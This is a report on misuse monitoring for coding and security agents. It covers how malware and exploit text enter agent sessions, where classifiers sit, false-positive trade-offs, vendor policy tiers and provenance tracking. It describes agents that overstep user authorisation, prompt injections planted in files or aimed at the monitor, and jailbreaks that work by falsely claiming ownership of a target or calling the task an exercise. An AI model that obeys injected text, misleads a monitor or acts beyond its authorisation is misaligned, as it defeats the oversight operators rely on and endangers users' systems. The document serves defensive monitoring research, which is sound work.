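# Monitoring coding and security agents for misuse when their sessions contain exploit code and malware

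## What an agent's session contains and why monitors misread it

A coding agent uses a large language model to read files, run commands and edit code for a user. A security agent does the same with security material, sorting alerts, reading attack logs and taking malware apart. Both attackers and defenders can use these abilities, so companies that offer such agents run misuse monitors alongside them. A monitor is a separate system that reads a session and scores it for signs that someone is using the agent to break into or damage computers. A session is everything the user, the agent and its tools exchange during a job.

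Coding and security agents' sessions contain a lot of text that looks dangerous, much of which the user neither wrote nor asked for. An analyst studying an attack and a criminal carrying one out may have nearly the same text in their sessions. Anyone who runs or evaluates a monitor therefore has to work out whose intent the dangerous text shows, how false alarms harm the people whose honest work they interrupt, and how to test a monitor on this kind of material.

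### The agent loop

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes an agent as "a language model run in a loop". At each step the model reads the conversation so far and produces either text or a tool call, a structured request for an action such as running a shell command. The agent's software carries out the request and appends the tool result, such as a file's contents or a command's output, to the conversation. Then the model runs again.

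Anthropic's documentation for building on its Claude Code agent gives an example in which a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in one file. The model runs the test suite, and the tool result shows three failures. The model then reads the source and test files, edits the source, and reruns the tests, which pass. It finishes with a short message about the fix, and the agent's loop stops because that message contains no tool call. The user typed one line, and the model and its tools produced the rest of the session.

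The agent sends the session history back to the model at every call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that each request in OpenAI's Codex carries the instructions, the tool definitions, the user's messages and all earlier tool calls with their results, so the previous prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. A single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls. GitHub's *The agent loop* describes the same arrangement for the Copilot command-line agent.

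Kumar (2026), in *TurnCost*, puts the growth into a formula. Let $C_t$ be the number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads) sent at call $t$, $o_j$ the tokens the model generates at call $j$, and $r_j$ the tool result that follows. Then

$$C_t = C_0 + \sum_{j<t}(o_j + r_j).$$

Any text that enters an agent's session at call $j$ appears in every later call. If an agent reads a malware string just after call 10 of a 100-call session, the model receives that string 90 times, and so does any monitor that reads whole requests.

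*Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) measured how much stored context Claude Code re-read in one engineer's 42 sessions over ten weeks. Re-reads made up 94.8% of nearly a billion tokens, about 260 for every token the model generated. In the longer sessions, the stored context per call grew from about 70,000 tokens in the first tenth of the session to 372,000 in the last. The ratio won't be the same for every engineer, but the growth follows from the agent loop itself.

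A model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once, limits how long a conversation can grow. Near that limit, the agent compacts the conversation by replacing older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns developers that specific instructions from early in a conversation may not survive this. That matters for a monitor because the user's first message may be the only one that plainly states the purpose of the job. Codex now replaces the old history with a list that includes an encrypted item, which an outside monitor reading the request can't inspect.

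### How dangerous text gets in

Most of the text in an agent's session comes in through tools. *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examined real users' sessions with current models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that tool results take up the largest share of the context and keep growing. In older measurements, tool results made up about 84% of an average turn of SWE-agent, a research coding agent (*The Complexity Trap*, 2025), and reading files and directories accounted for 76.1% of the tokens that another agent used (*SWE-Pruner*, 2026).

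In 600 published recordings of coding agents, Kumar found that sessions were long because the agents took many turns, with medians from 60 to 134. The median tool result held 118 to 286 tokens, depending on the model and the software around it, and huge build logs were rare, near the ninety-ninth percentile of size. So an attack will often reach a monitor in pieces (a function, then a log line, then a configuration file) spread over dozens of calls.

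Ordinary users work in much the same way. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers, with 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls, or roughly nine calls per prompt. More than 45% of the calls were shell commands. The most common specific request was to understand existing code, which almost always requires the agent to read a lot of it.

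Incidental content is dangerous-looking text that enters a session this way, through files, logs or tool results, without the user having asked the agent to produce it. It comes in several kinds:

- Repositories hold exploit code kept as a regression test, so that a repaired flaw stays repaired, and test payloads that imitate hostile input.
- Tickets hold bug reports with a demonstration of the bug attached, which for a security bug means a demonstration of the attack.
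- Logs hold whatever the intruder typed. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) recounts an analysis that meant submitting real attack commands and exploit payloads to commercial models, whose providers' guardrails blocked it.
- Malware samples are the real thing, and an analyst's agent opens them because reading them is the job.

Users do not always know in advance that a job is security work. On March 24, 2026, an engineer, Callum McMahon, asked Claude Code to look into a frozen laptop. The cause turned out to be a poisoned release of litellm, a Python package. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* shows how a single conversation went from routine troubleshooting to malware analysis and public disclosure. Willison (2026) notes in *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack* that Claude confirmed the malicious code in an isolated container and suggested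 whom to contact at PyPI, the public index that distributed the package. A monitor that looked for a stated security purpose at the start of the session would not have found one.

Some incidental content is itself an attack. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in data that the agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them as if they came from the user. Message labels don't reliably show who wrote the messages. Anthropic's development kit reports tool results to the developer's program in a message type named UserMessage, and Codex adds its own messages under the user role, for instance to describe the working directory.

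### Two sessions with the same malware

Suppose a company's incident responders create a repository after a break-in, with a malware sample from a server, the server's logs, and their own notes. Two users open this repository with the same agent in separate sessions. One wants a detection rule, a pattern that security software can use to recognise the sample elsewhere, while the other wants the agent to adapt the sample for use against a new organisation that has not given permission.

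| Stage | Detection session | Adaptation session |
|---|---|---|
| Opening request | Explain what the sample does | The same |
| Tool results | The sample, the logs, the notes | The same |
| Agent's first answer | An account of the sample's behaviour | The same |
| Second request | Write a rule that recognises the sample | Change the sample to work against the new target |
| Agent's final work | A detection rule | An altered sample |

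The two sessions share nearly all their text and differ only at the second request. The categories that Anthropic published in July 2026 for the safety classifiers on Claude Fable 5 treat malware reverse engineering and log analysis as benign use, so the opening stages of both sessions are benign. Writing the rule continues that defensive work, but the categories prohibit modifying malware.

A monitor that counts alarming strings could easily rank the detection session as more suspicious than the adaptation session. A detection rule often contains distinctive fragments of the malware it is meant to catch, so the agent's own output looks suspicious. The change in the adaptation session may be only a few unremarkable lines, and the user need not mention an attack. A request to "get it working for the other network" would be enough, and it would be ordinary in most software projects.

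### Where a monitor can sit

Pramod and colleagues define a monitor by what information it gets from the session, how often it scores, and how it turns that information into a suspicion score. The monitor raises a flag when the score reaches a chosen threshold.

A request monitor reads the model's input before the model answers. If it reads the full request, it processes the malware sample again at every call in both example sessions. If it reads only the newest user message, it avoids this repetition but may lack the context to identify what "it" refers to in "get it working for the other network". In April 2026, PiunikaWeb (2026) relayed complaints from security researchers that earlier content in a Claude Code conversation could get even a simple follow-up message blocked, forcing them to start over. These user reports don't establish how the classifier read the history, but they are what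 one would expect from a filter that scores the whole request.

An output monitor reads the model's answers and tool calls. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, point out that a second language model can inspect each output before the user receives it or a tool executes it, though each check adds computation and delay. Pramod and colleagues favour monitoring the agent's responses whatever the threat, arguing that only the agent's actions can cause the harm, whoever supplied the dangerous text. This helps with the adaptation session, where the agent altered the sample itself, but the monitor can still misread the detection rule, which the agent also wrote and which quotes the malware.

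A small classifier called a probe can also monitor the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) and produce a score at every token.

The remaining option is to review stored sessions after the fact. A reviewer who has the record of a session, called a trace, can read the second request before deciding what the first one was for. Anthropic lists this offline monitoring as a layer separate from its real-time classifiers and access controls. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that its investigators found and disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The drawback of reviewing sessions later is that an attacker may already have copied data out of a network, and nobody can recall it.

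A stored trace can also be incomplete. In 48% of the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, the agent gave at least one task to a subagent. A subagent is a second instance with its own context, and it returns only its final response to the main agent. Vartziotis and colleagues found the subagents' calls in separate transcripts, so a reviewer who reads only the main transcript sees the subagent's conclusion but not the files it read or the commands it ran.

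### False positives and misses

A false positive is a flag on a harmless item, such as any flag in the detection session. A miss is a harmful item that the monitor doesn't flag, as when the adaptation session finishes without a flag. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the monitor flags, and recall is the share of harmful items that it flags.

Neither rate means much unless the reader knows what the items are. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a session of 100 harmless requests would be $1 - 0.999^{100}$, or about 9.5%. Because a single false flag can interrupt a harmless session, Alfano and colleagues set their thresholds by whole sessions. But independence is a poor assumption here. The same malware reappears in every request, so the errors will tend to cluster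 in the sessions of people who work with such material. The average false-flag rate over all users can therefore be very low even if malware analysts are flagged often.

Monitors misread these sessions partly because of their vocabulary. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 prompts from student teams defending live systems in a competition. Language models refused prompts containing words like "exploit" or "payload" at 2.72 times the rate of comparable neutral ones. They treated the language of attack as evidence of attack, although every prompt came from a defender. The study measured refusals of single prompts by models from 2024, so it doesn't show how often a separate monitor errs over a long session today.

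Other false positives are deliberate. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of benign and low-risk requests that its classifiers block in order to catch more of the similar harmful ones. On its help page for verified security professionals, Anthropic warns that the classifiers on its generally available models may interrupt malware analysis, which it lists as benign. The classifiers could therefore stop the user in the detection session even though that user did nothing the policy forbids.

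A monitor that scores these two sessions mainly on the text they share will give them nearly the same score, so moving the threshold will either let both users continue or stop them both. To tell the sessions apart, the monitor has to give weight to the second request and what the agent did in response, which are a small part of a long session.

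## Defining misuse when attackers and defenders do the same work

Whether a monitor's flag is correct depends on the written policy that defines misuse. For example, a system's owner may commission an attack, called a penetration test, to find the system's weak points. A monitor on Claude Fable 5 should flag a request for such a test, because Anthropic aims to block penetration testing on that model whoever asks for it. Under the policy that Alfano and colleagues apply at Reflection AI, the same flag would be a false positive unless the user had an offensive purpose.

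Developers usually write a detailed policy first, then derive example requests from it and train a model to refuse or flag accordingly, as Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*. Any ambiguity in the policy carries over into the training labels. If the test labels come from the same policy, the monitor can score well and still handle the ambiguous cases badly.

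Linder and colleagues, most of them at the AI security company Irregular, give an example of how unclear the line between misuse and legitimate work can be. They wrote two prompts that differed only in their preamble. Both asked for a search of a company's cloud storage for files with names like "password", which were to be downloaded before the access logs were cleared. Three leading models refused one prompt and complied with the other.

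### Anthropic's categories

For its Opus and Sonnet models, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* separates two kinds of activity that the company blocks by default. Prohibited use is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware. High-risk dual-use work, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, also has legitimate defensive applications. (Dual-use work in general is security work that serves attackers and defenders alike.)

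Mitchell (July 2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, writes that a request to Fable 5 can be allowed, monitored or blocked.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, denial of service, developing or modifying malware, evading security software, moving stolen data out of a network | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, credential attacks, privilege escalation | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
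| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Secure coding, patching, log analysis, incident response, malware reverse engineering | Allow |

Monitoring presumably applies to the low-risk requests that get through, since Anthropic intends to block everything above them in the table and allow everything below.

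Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the techniques on its prohibited list, including data exfiltration and defence evasion. For example, a red team (staff or contractors who imitate an attacker) might copy dummy files out of a network to see whether anyone notices. Anthropic prohibits these techniques because they are far more useful to attackers than to defenders, or because the potential harm is so high. A monitor that enforces the list will therefore stop some honest people, and those flags are correct under this policy.

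Anthropic distinguishes legitimate from harmful high-risk dual-use work by who is doing it and under what authorisation. Exploit code doesn't reliably show either. Anthropic intends to block both prohibited and high-risk requests on Fable 5, so users of that model won't notice which category a request fell into. The distinction between the two categories matters when deciding what to allow for users whose authorisation Anthropic has checked.

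Anthropic treats the search for vulnerabilities as high-risk when Fable 5 could find flaws that other widely available models can't easily find, and as low-risk when those models can. A request could therefore change category because a competitor released a better model. In its draft scale for rating jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), Anthropic makes a similar point with Log4Shell, a severe software flaw from 2021. A model that found it in December 2021 would have helped attackers a great deal, but finding it today gives them nothing because every scanner already detects it. Since categories can change over time, anyone who labels test sessions should record the date and policy version with each label.

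The policy also has to define what the monitor doesn't cover. Anthropic's cyber classifiers exclude game cheating, captcha solving, crypto wallet theft and fraud without malware, though separate classifiers cover some of these. If an agent helps someone run a purely social scam, that doesn't count as a miss for the cyber monitor.

### Purpose, content and permission

Alfano and colleagues sort techniques by whether the user's purpose affects how they are judged. Objectives that use purely defensive techniques, such as developing a patch, always count as harmless. Dual-use techniques, such as penetration testing or network scanning, count as harmful only when the user has an offensive or malicious purpose. Purely malicious techniques, such as deploying worms (malware that spreads by itself) or stealing credentials, always count as harmful.

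Anthropic classifies credential theft as high-risk dual use, along with password guessing. So Reflection AI's policy is stricter than Anthropic's on credential theft and looser on penetration testing. Such differences make error rates from two companies hard to compare, even when both count the same kind of item.

A rule that turns on purpose requires the monitor to infer purpose, and Linder and colleagues doubt that it can do so from a request alone, because malicious users hide their aims. They propose judging the technical content instead, on five properties:

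- how much of an attack the answer would complete
- how much harm that attack could do
- how much expertise the answer supplies
- how much the answer could improve someone's defences
- how often legitimate users make such a request

Experts labelled prompts on these properties and deliberately ignored any stated intent. An organisation can choose its own cut-off. The most restrictive sample policy allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit.

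This approach works well on requests that look alike but differ in substance. One example pairs a request to make a script start automatically when someone logs in to Windows with a request to make software load whenever a Cisco Meraki network device boots. MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques, puts both under the same heading. On Windows, this is a common administrative task, and antivirus software would probably catch an attacker who tried it. On the network device, it is rarer, harder to detect, and takes more skill. A monitor that scored requests by their ATT&CK heading would give both the same score.

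However, content can't settle every case. A port scan by a network's owner may have the same content as one by an intruder, so Linder and colleagues' framework has to treat both the same way. The labels also depend on judgement, and their experts disagreed about how much expertise it takes to extract data from NTDS.dit, the file in which a Windows domain stores its password hashes.

A user's statement of malicious intent is stronger evidence than a claim of good intent. Anthropic prohibits any request with stated malicious intent, which is reasonable because honest users have little reason to state one. But anyone can claim good intent. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, from Cisco's threat intelligence group Talos, found that attackers could often get a model to comply simply by claiming to own the equipment. Calling the job a bug bounty or a capture-the-flag exercise (a hacking contest)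 also worked. Honest users may get the opposite result. In the prompts from the student defence competition, explicit statements of authorisation made refusals more likely.

Alfano and colleagues treat claims that work is an exercise more strictly than did the models that Cisco Talos observed attackers using. They instruct classifiers that "exercise framing is not a blanket exception" and that containment must cover every relevant operation. If a user practises on an isolated machine and then points the same tool at a live server, the isolation doesn't excuse using it on the server.

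### What the agent does with the code

An agent can handle dangerous code in several ways, and policy writers must decide which count as misuse. Linder and colleagues illustrate this with four requests about one private codebase. The mildest is to look for syntax errors. The second is to look for common security vulnerabilities, and the third is to also write an exploit for any that the agent finds. The most serious adds finding targets on the internet and running the exploit against them. The agent reads the same code each time, but its contribution to a possible attack grows from almost nothing to nearly all of the work.

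Their five properties don't distinguish helping with an attack from executing it. Linder and colleagues suggest adding that distinction, because an organisation might reasonably let an agent write attack code but forbid it to run the code. An agent with a shell may need only one tool call to go from writing the code to running it.

The detection and adaptation sessions, which start from the same malware sample, show how much depends on the verbs in the policy. A monitor's designer working from Anthropic's Fable 5 categories might reason as follows:

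| What the agent does with the sample | Probable category | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Reads and explains it | Benign, as reverse engineering | None |
| Runs it on an isolated machine to watch it | Benign, as reverse engineering | The examples don't mention running malware |
| Removes a check so that it will run in the lab | Prohibited, as modification | Analysts do this in order to reverse engineer a sample |
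| Quotes it in a detection rule | Benign, as defensive work | The output contains pieces of malware |
| Adapts it to a new target | Prohibited, as modification | The change may be small |

The removed check is the hard case because an analyst may have to make the same edit. Some malware won't run if it detects that someone is studying it, so the analyst may need to alter the sample to observe what it does. Read literally, the ban on modifying malware covers that edit. The ban on "debugging" malware has the same problem, since the word can mean repairing malware that doesn't work or stepping through it in a debugger to learn what it does. Anthropic surely doesn't mean to prohibit stepping through malware under one heading and allow it under another, but people who label sessions for training need that in writing, or they will label such cases inconsistently.

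The policy must also specify whether the label applies to the request, the response or the whole session. Alfano and colleagues divide each session into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and label each chunk separately. They tell their classifiers to judge requests by what the user asked for and assistance by what the agent supplied. In the adaptation session, the request to alter the sample is harmful even if the agent refuses, and the refusal is harmless. If the agent complies, its edit is also harmful, because earlier context can show what the changed lines belong to. If the user then asks the agent to correct the spelling in the incident notes, that request is harmless, because an earlier harmful act doesn't make everything after it harmful.

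Spelling out what counts as misuse takes a long document. The prompt that Alfano and colleagues gave their comparison classifiers contains 42 detailed policy questions, each with examples of what it covers, what it doesn't and how the two differ.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

A more detailed policy can't add evidence of a user's authorisation to the text of a session. Under verified access, a company gets that evidence by checking who users are and what security work they do, then loosens its safeguards for them. Anthropic's version used to have a single level. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, in place since October 2026, that apply to recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. It doesn't list Fable models.

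| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, detection engineering, triage and validation of vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, imitation of real attackers, offensive tools, exploit development | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
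| Applicants | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Number of users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Security controls | Multi-factor sign-in, access keys replaced at least weekly | Phishing-resistant sign-in, weekly key replacement, company accounts and devices, outbound network controls, background checks | The same, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
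| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

The work under Defense Access overlaps heavily with the benign category for Fable 5. Defense Access reduces interruptions to work that the policy already permits, while Red Team Access allows work that Anthropic otherwise blocks.

Anthropic asks for more evidence at higher tiers. Individuals applying for Defense Access show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work. From December 15, 2026, Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant sign-in and rule out long-lived keys, the secret strings programs use to identify themselves.

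For Red Team Access, a testing firm can cite a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for reporting a vulnerability. A small firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. An in-house red team must document the company's security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews every Specialized application with the US government, and asks applicants which activities they can't do with Red Team Access.

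An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page lists reasons Anthropic may turn an organisation down, including the legal environment it operates in and the risk that someone could compel it to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

Approval normally covers only work on the organisation's own systems. A security firm needs separate approval for each service in which it uses the programme for clients. In a managed service, the client may receive finished work but may not prompt the model. If the incident responders in the paired example came from an outside firm, Defense Access alone would not cover their detection rule.

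Every tier prohibits some activity, including mass destruction of data or devices, denial of service, physical damage, extortion, election interference and anything with stated malicious intent. This list is shorter than the prohibited category for Fable 5 and omits malware development and defence evasion, but Anthropic presents it as partial, so both may still be prohibited. The earlier single-level programme was stricter, since approval lifted blocks only on dual-use work. Red Team Access now includes offensive tools and the imitation of real attackers, and a team can hardly imitate a careful attacker without trying to evade detection. Someone labelling a red team's sessions would therefore need a more exact rule than the public list. The adaptation session is easier to label because every offensive tier requires authorised work and its target has given no permission.

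Organisations that join the programme must normally let Anthropic keep their data so that it can watch for misuse, and by default they must allow humans to review automated safety flags. An organisation that already has a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos models can use the programme internally without retention. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations hold the data in cloud storage they control.

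The retention requirement follows from loosening the real-time blocks. If Anthropic lets a red team's requests through, it has to rely more on reviewing sessions afterwards, which is possible only if the sessions are kept. This is a drawback for defenders, whose sessions may contain logs with customers' personal data or passwords that an intruder has stolen.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

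OpenAI runs a similar programme. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how responses to the same request differ by access level. One request was for a working demonstration of a published vulnerability in React, a widely used web framework. GPT-5.5 declined with default safeguards, but with Trusted Access it wrote the exploit and a vulnerable practice server to try it on. The next request was to test the exploit on a live target. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declined, while the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber built a workflow for attacking the target and tested it on the local practice server.

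OpenAI thus distinguished producing an exploit from using it on a live system. Nothing in the prompt showed who owned the target, so the user's access level was the only evidence of permission.

The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. According to OpenAI, Daybreak Blue is for vulnerability triage, code review, malware analysis, incident response and similar work. Daybreak Red is for advanced, authorised security assessments and controlled vulnerability research. Individuals can apply only for Blue. Anthropic similarly limits individuals to Defense Access.

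Anthropic offers the same families of models in every tier and varies the permitted work. OpenAI varies both the work and the models. For instance, Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised security model, requires another approval in addition to Red.

Daybreak is also off by default. An administrator enables it for particular users or projects, and in the Codex app the user then switches it on for a request. Anyone running a monitor can use this setting to see which requests the user regards as security work. Daybreak doesn't help a user who starts on an ordinary bug and later discovers malware, unless that user thinks to turn it on.

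OpenAI's policy defines cyber abuse as compromising the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information system. The definition includes dual-use work that someone does with malicious intent, without authorisation, or beyond the authorisation they have. An account check can't detect the last of these, because a tester with permission to attack one server may use the same account and tools to attack another that belongs to somebody else. To catch this, a monitor needs information on which systems the permission covers.

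OpenAI's Daybreak approval doesn't include zero data retention, which organisations arrange separately. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide, a project that uses GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention must set up Private Safety Processing.

### What an identity check adds

The case for verification is easiest to see in terms of odds. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{attack}\mid\text{text})}{P(\text{defence}\mid\text{text})}=\frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{defence})}\times\frac{P(\text{text}\mid\text{attack})}{P(\text{text}\mid\text{defence})}.$$

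When attackers and defenders write the same thing, the last fraction is close to 1, and even a perfect reader of the text can barely improve on the starting odds. Verification changes those starting odds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one exploit request in 200 from unchecked accounts serves an attack, against one in 5,000 from verified accounts. Blocking all such requests would stop 199 harmless requests for each harmful one from unchecked accounts, and 4,999 from verified accounts. A company could sensibly block the requests from unchecked accounts and allow those from verified accounts, even if it couldn't tell harmful requests from harmless ones by their text.

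These odds will change, because looser safeguards make a verified account worth stealing. Both companies' security requirements address this. OpenAI requires individuals to register a physical security key and doesn't accept a passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager instead. Anthropic's weekly replacement of keys limits how long a stolen one works, although a week is long enough for a break-in. Strong sign-in protects less against an intruder who already controls a signed-in laptop, or an employee who misuses genuine access. Company devices, network controls and background checks reduce those risks for Red Team Access but don't remove them.

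Even a quick two-day approval is slow for a company responding to an intruder in its network. The engineer whose frozen laptop turned out to be running a poisoned litellm package had no reason to apply for verification beforehand. Verification suits people who know that security is their job, but a monitor still has to treat unverified users fairly.

Independent researchers face a harder limit, because no individual can apply for Red Team Access or Daybreak Red, however good their record. Anthropic admits bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, to Defense Access, which covers validating a vulnerability but not developing exploits. But hunters usually prove a flaw is real by exploiting it, so they may need to do work their access doesn't cover to complete a single report. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*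 (2026) describes a new centre of power, in which AI companies help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools.

The checks also go wrong. Anthropic expects to decline some eligible applicants by mistake. OpenAI removed access from some individual Blue users after finding a technical fault in its verification process. It asked them to reapply but did not guarantee approval.

Approved users can still run into refusals, too. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models completed a set of advanced requests, such as building exploit chains and bypassing authentication. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its standard safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% under Daybreak Red. Blue removed the system-level guardrails from GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model's training still led it to refuse nearly everything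 in the set, so switching off the monitor alone can change little. The requests were of a kind meant for Red, so the figures don't show that Blue users struggle with ordinary defensive work.

OpenAI's troubleshooting guide distinguishes system-level messages, which block, slow or reroute a request, from refusals by the model. An operator investigating a verified user's complaint needs a record of which occurred, because changing the monitor's policy or threshold will not fix a refusal by the model.

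## Tracing dangerous text to whoever put it in the session

Before a monitor treats a dangerous passage as evidence about the user, it needs the passage's provenance, a record of whether the user, the agent, a tool or a third party put it in the session. An identity check doesn't show this, because it only shows who holds the account.

### Sender, receiver and content

Pramod and colleagues represent each message in a trace as

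$$m_t=(s_t,r_t,c_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the sender of message $t$, $r_t$ is the receiver and $c_t$ is the text. The detection and adaptation sessions open with the same four messages. The user asks the agent to explain the malware sample, the agent tells a tool to open the file, the tool sends back the malware, and the agent sends the user an explanation. At that point the malware has travelled only from a tool to the agent, so it says very little about either user.

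The receiver field also matters, because an agent that sends exploit code to a shell is taking an action rather than just answering the user. A policy that lets an agent write attack code but not run it depends on this field.

The sender of a piece of text may not have written it, though. When a tool opens a server log, the tool is the sender, but an intruder may have typed the commands in the log weeks earlier. If the user pastes that log into the chat, the user becomes the sender. To find the author, whoever runs the monitor needs other records, such as a repository's change history or a list of the files the user uploaded.

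| Origin of the passage | What it shows about the user | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| The user typed it | What the user asked for or claimed | Whether the claim is true, or whether the user pasted someone else's words |
| The user supplied it in a file | The user wanted the agent to have the file | Whether the user wrote it, read it or wants the agent to obey it |
| A tool fetched it | The job led the agent there | Whether the user knew what was in it |
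| A third party planted it | The user may be a target | Whether the agent acted on it |
| The agent wrote it | What the session produced | Whether the user asked for it, or whether the agent was quoting |

In a raw trace, a file from the user, a page the agent found and a passage a stranger planted can all look the same, because each arrives as a tool result.

### Following text from a file to an action

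*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance in agents, recommends a single chain that links the source of the data, the arguments the agent passed to a tool, the tool's output, and whatever later used that output. Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026) built *Agent-Sentry*, a defence against prompt injection, on a similar record. For every argument in a tool call, it stores which earlier messages the argument came from and whether the agent copied it verbatim, derived it or generated it.

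This kind of record would give a monitor grounds to treat the quoted malware and the altered malware in the paired sessions differently. In the detection session, it would trace the suspicious strings in the rule to the sample as verbatim copies. In the adaptation session, it would identify the changed lines as new and might trace the details of the new target to the user's message.

Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of successful injections on two benchmarks and allowed 95.1% of benign runs. But Sequeira and colleagues assume that the user is trustworthy, so these figures don't measure how well it catches malicious users. It also relies on the agent to report its own sources, and they don't fully trust those reports. A monitor can check for verbatim copying by searching earlier tool results, but has no similarly simple check for text the agent has reworded.

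Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes another way to mark sources, a system called FIDES that labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted. A tool's result inherits the most restrictive label among its inputs. Before a sensitive tool runs, ordinary software checks the labels. Because no language model makes that check, persuasive wording in a file can't change the outcome.

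The labels are less useful for malware work. Once untrusted content enters the agent's context, FIDES treats the rest of the run as untrusted unless the developer removes that content. In Microsoft's example, the tool that writes files can't run in an untrusted context without human approval. If both paired sessions used that setting and treated the sample as untrusted, the analyst would need approval to save a detection rule, and the other user would need it to save altered malware. The labels limit what an outsider can make the agent do, but they don't distinguish between two users who open the same file from an outsider.

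FIDES can also hide untrusted text from the main model and have a separate model without tools summarise it. This is safer, but the summary may omit the exact fragments that a detection rule needs. If a developer forgets to label a tool, FIDES treats its output as trusted, so a "trusted" label may reflect an oversight.

### What the monitor should read

If the monitor reads the paired sessions as text with no source labels, it can't distinguish the intruder's words from the user's in the detection session. That session contains malware, the intruder's commands and a request to write a rule, so a false positive is likely, perhaps as soon as the agent opens the first file. The adaptation session may set off an alert at the same point, before its user has asked for anything harmful. Raising the alert threshold would reduce these false alarms, but the monitor would then miss more real misuse.

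If the monitor reads everything with its source labelled, it can recognise the sample as a tool result and connect the rule's fragments to that sample. It can also work out what "it" refers to in "get it working for the other network". This gives the monitor the most information for judging both sessions, provided it takes the source labels into account.

Language models don't reliably identify who wrote a passage in their context. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) used probes to measure whom a model perceives as the source of a passage, and found that writing style outweighed the label. Text that sounded like a user registered mostly as user text, even inside a tool result. The study covered models that receive such text, not separate monitors, but a monitor built on a language model could make the same mistake. It would have many chances to, because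 logs and bug reports are full of commands and requests. An attacker could also plant text addressed to the monitor, arguing that the session is harmless.

A monitor that reads only user messages and agent actions avoids most of this text. It reads the analyst's question about the sample and the agent's command to open the file, but not the malware inside. It may still raise a false alarm later, when the agent writes a rule containing malware strings, because it can't tell that they are quotations. In the adaptation session, the monitor can catch a plainly worded request to alter malware for a new target. But if the user says only "get it working for the other network", the monitor has only that message and a small edit to an unidentified file, and may well miss the misuse.

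### What Anthropic and OpenAI let their classifiers read

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a design of this last kind. Auto mode lets the agent work without asking the user to approve each command, and a classifier decides which actions may go ahead. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the tool results and the agent's own prose from its input.

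Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that nothing in it, such as a claim that the user approved an action earlier, can lead the classifier to a bad decision. It removes tool results because hostile instructions enter the session through them. Anthropic argues that the classifier rarely needs the tool results. If a file contains instructions to send secret keys to an outside address, the classifier can block the transfer without reading the file, because the user never asked to send them.

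Anthropic also tried giving the classifier different inputs. When it read the agent's messages and tool results as well, it did worse at catching overeager actions, in which an agent trying to help goes beyond what the user authorised. When it read only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. With user messages included, the full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls from Anthropic employees' real work. It missed 17% of real overeager actions in a test that contained only 52.

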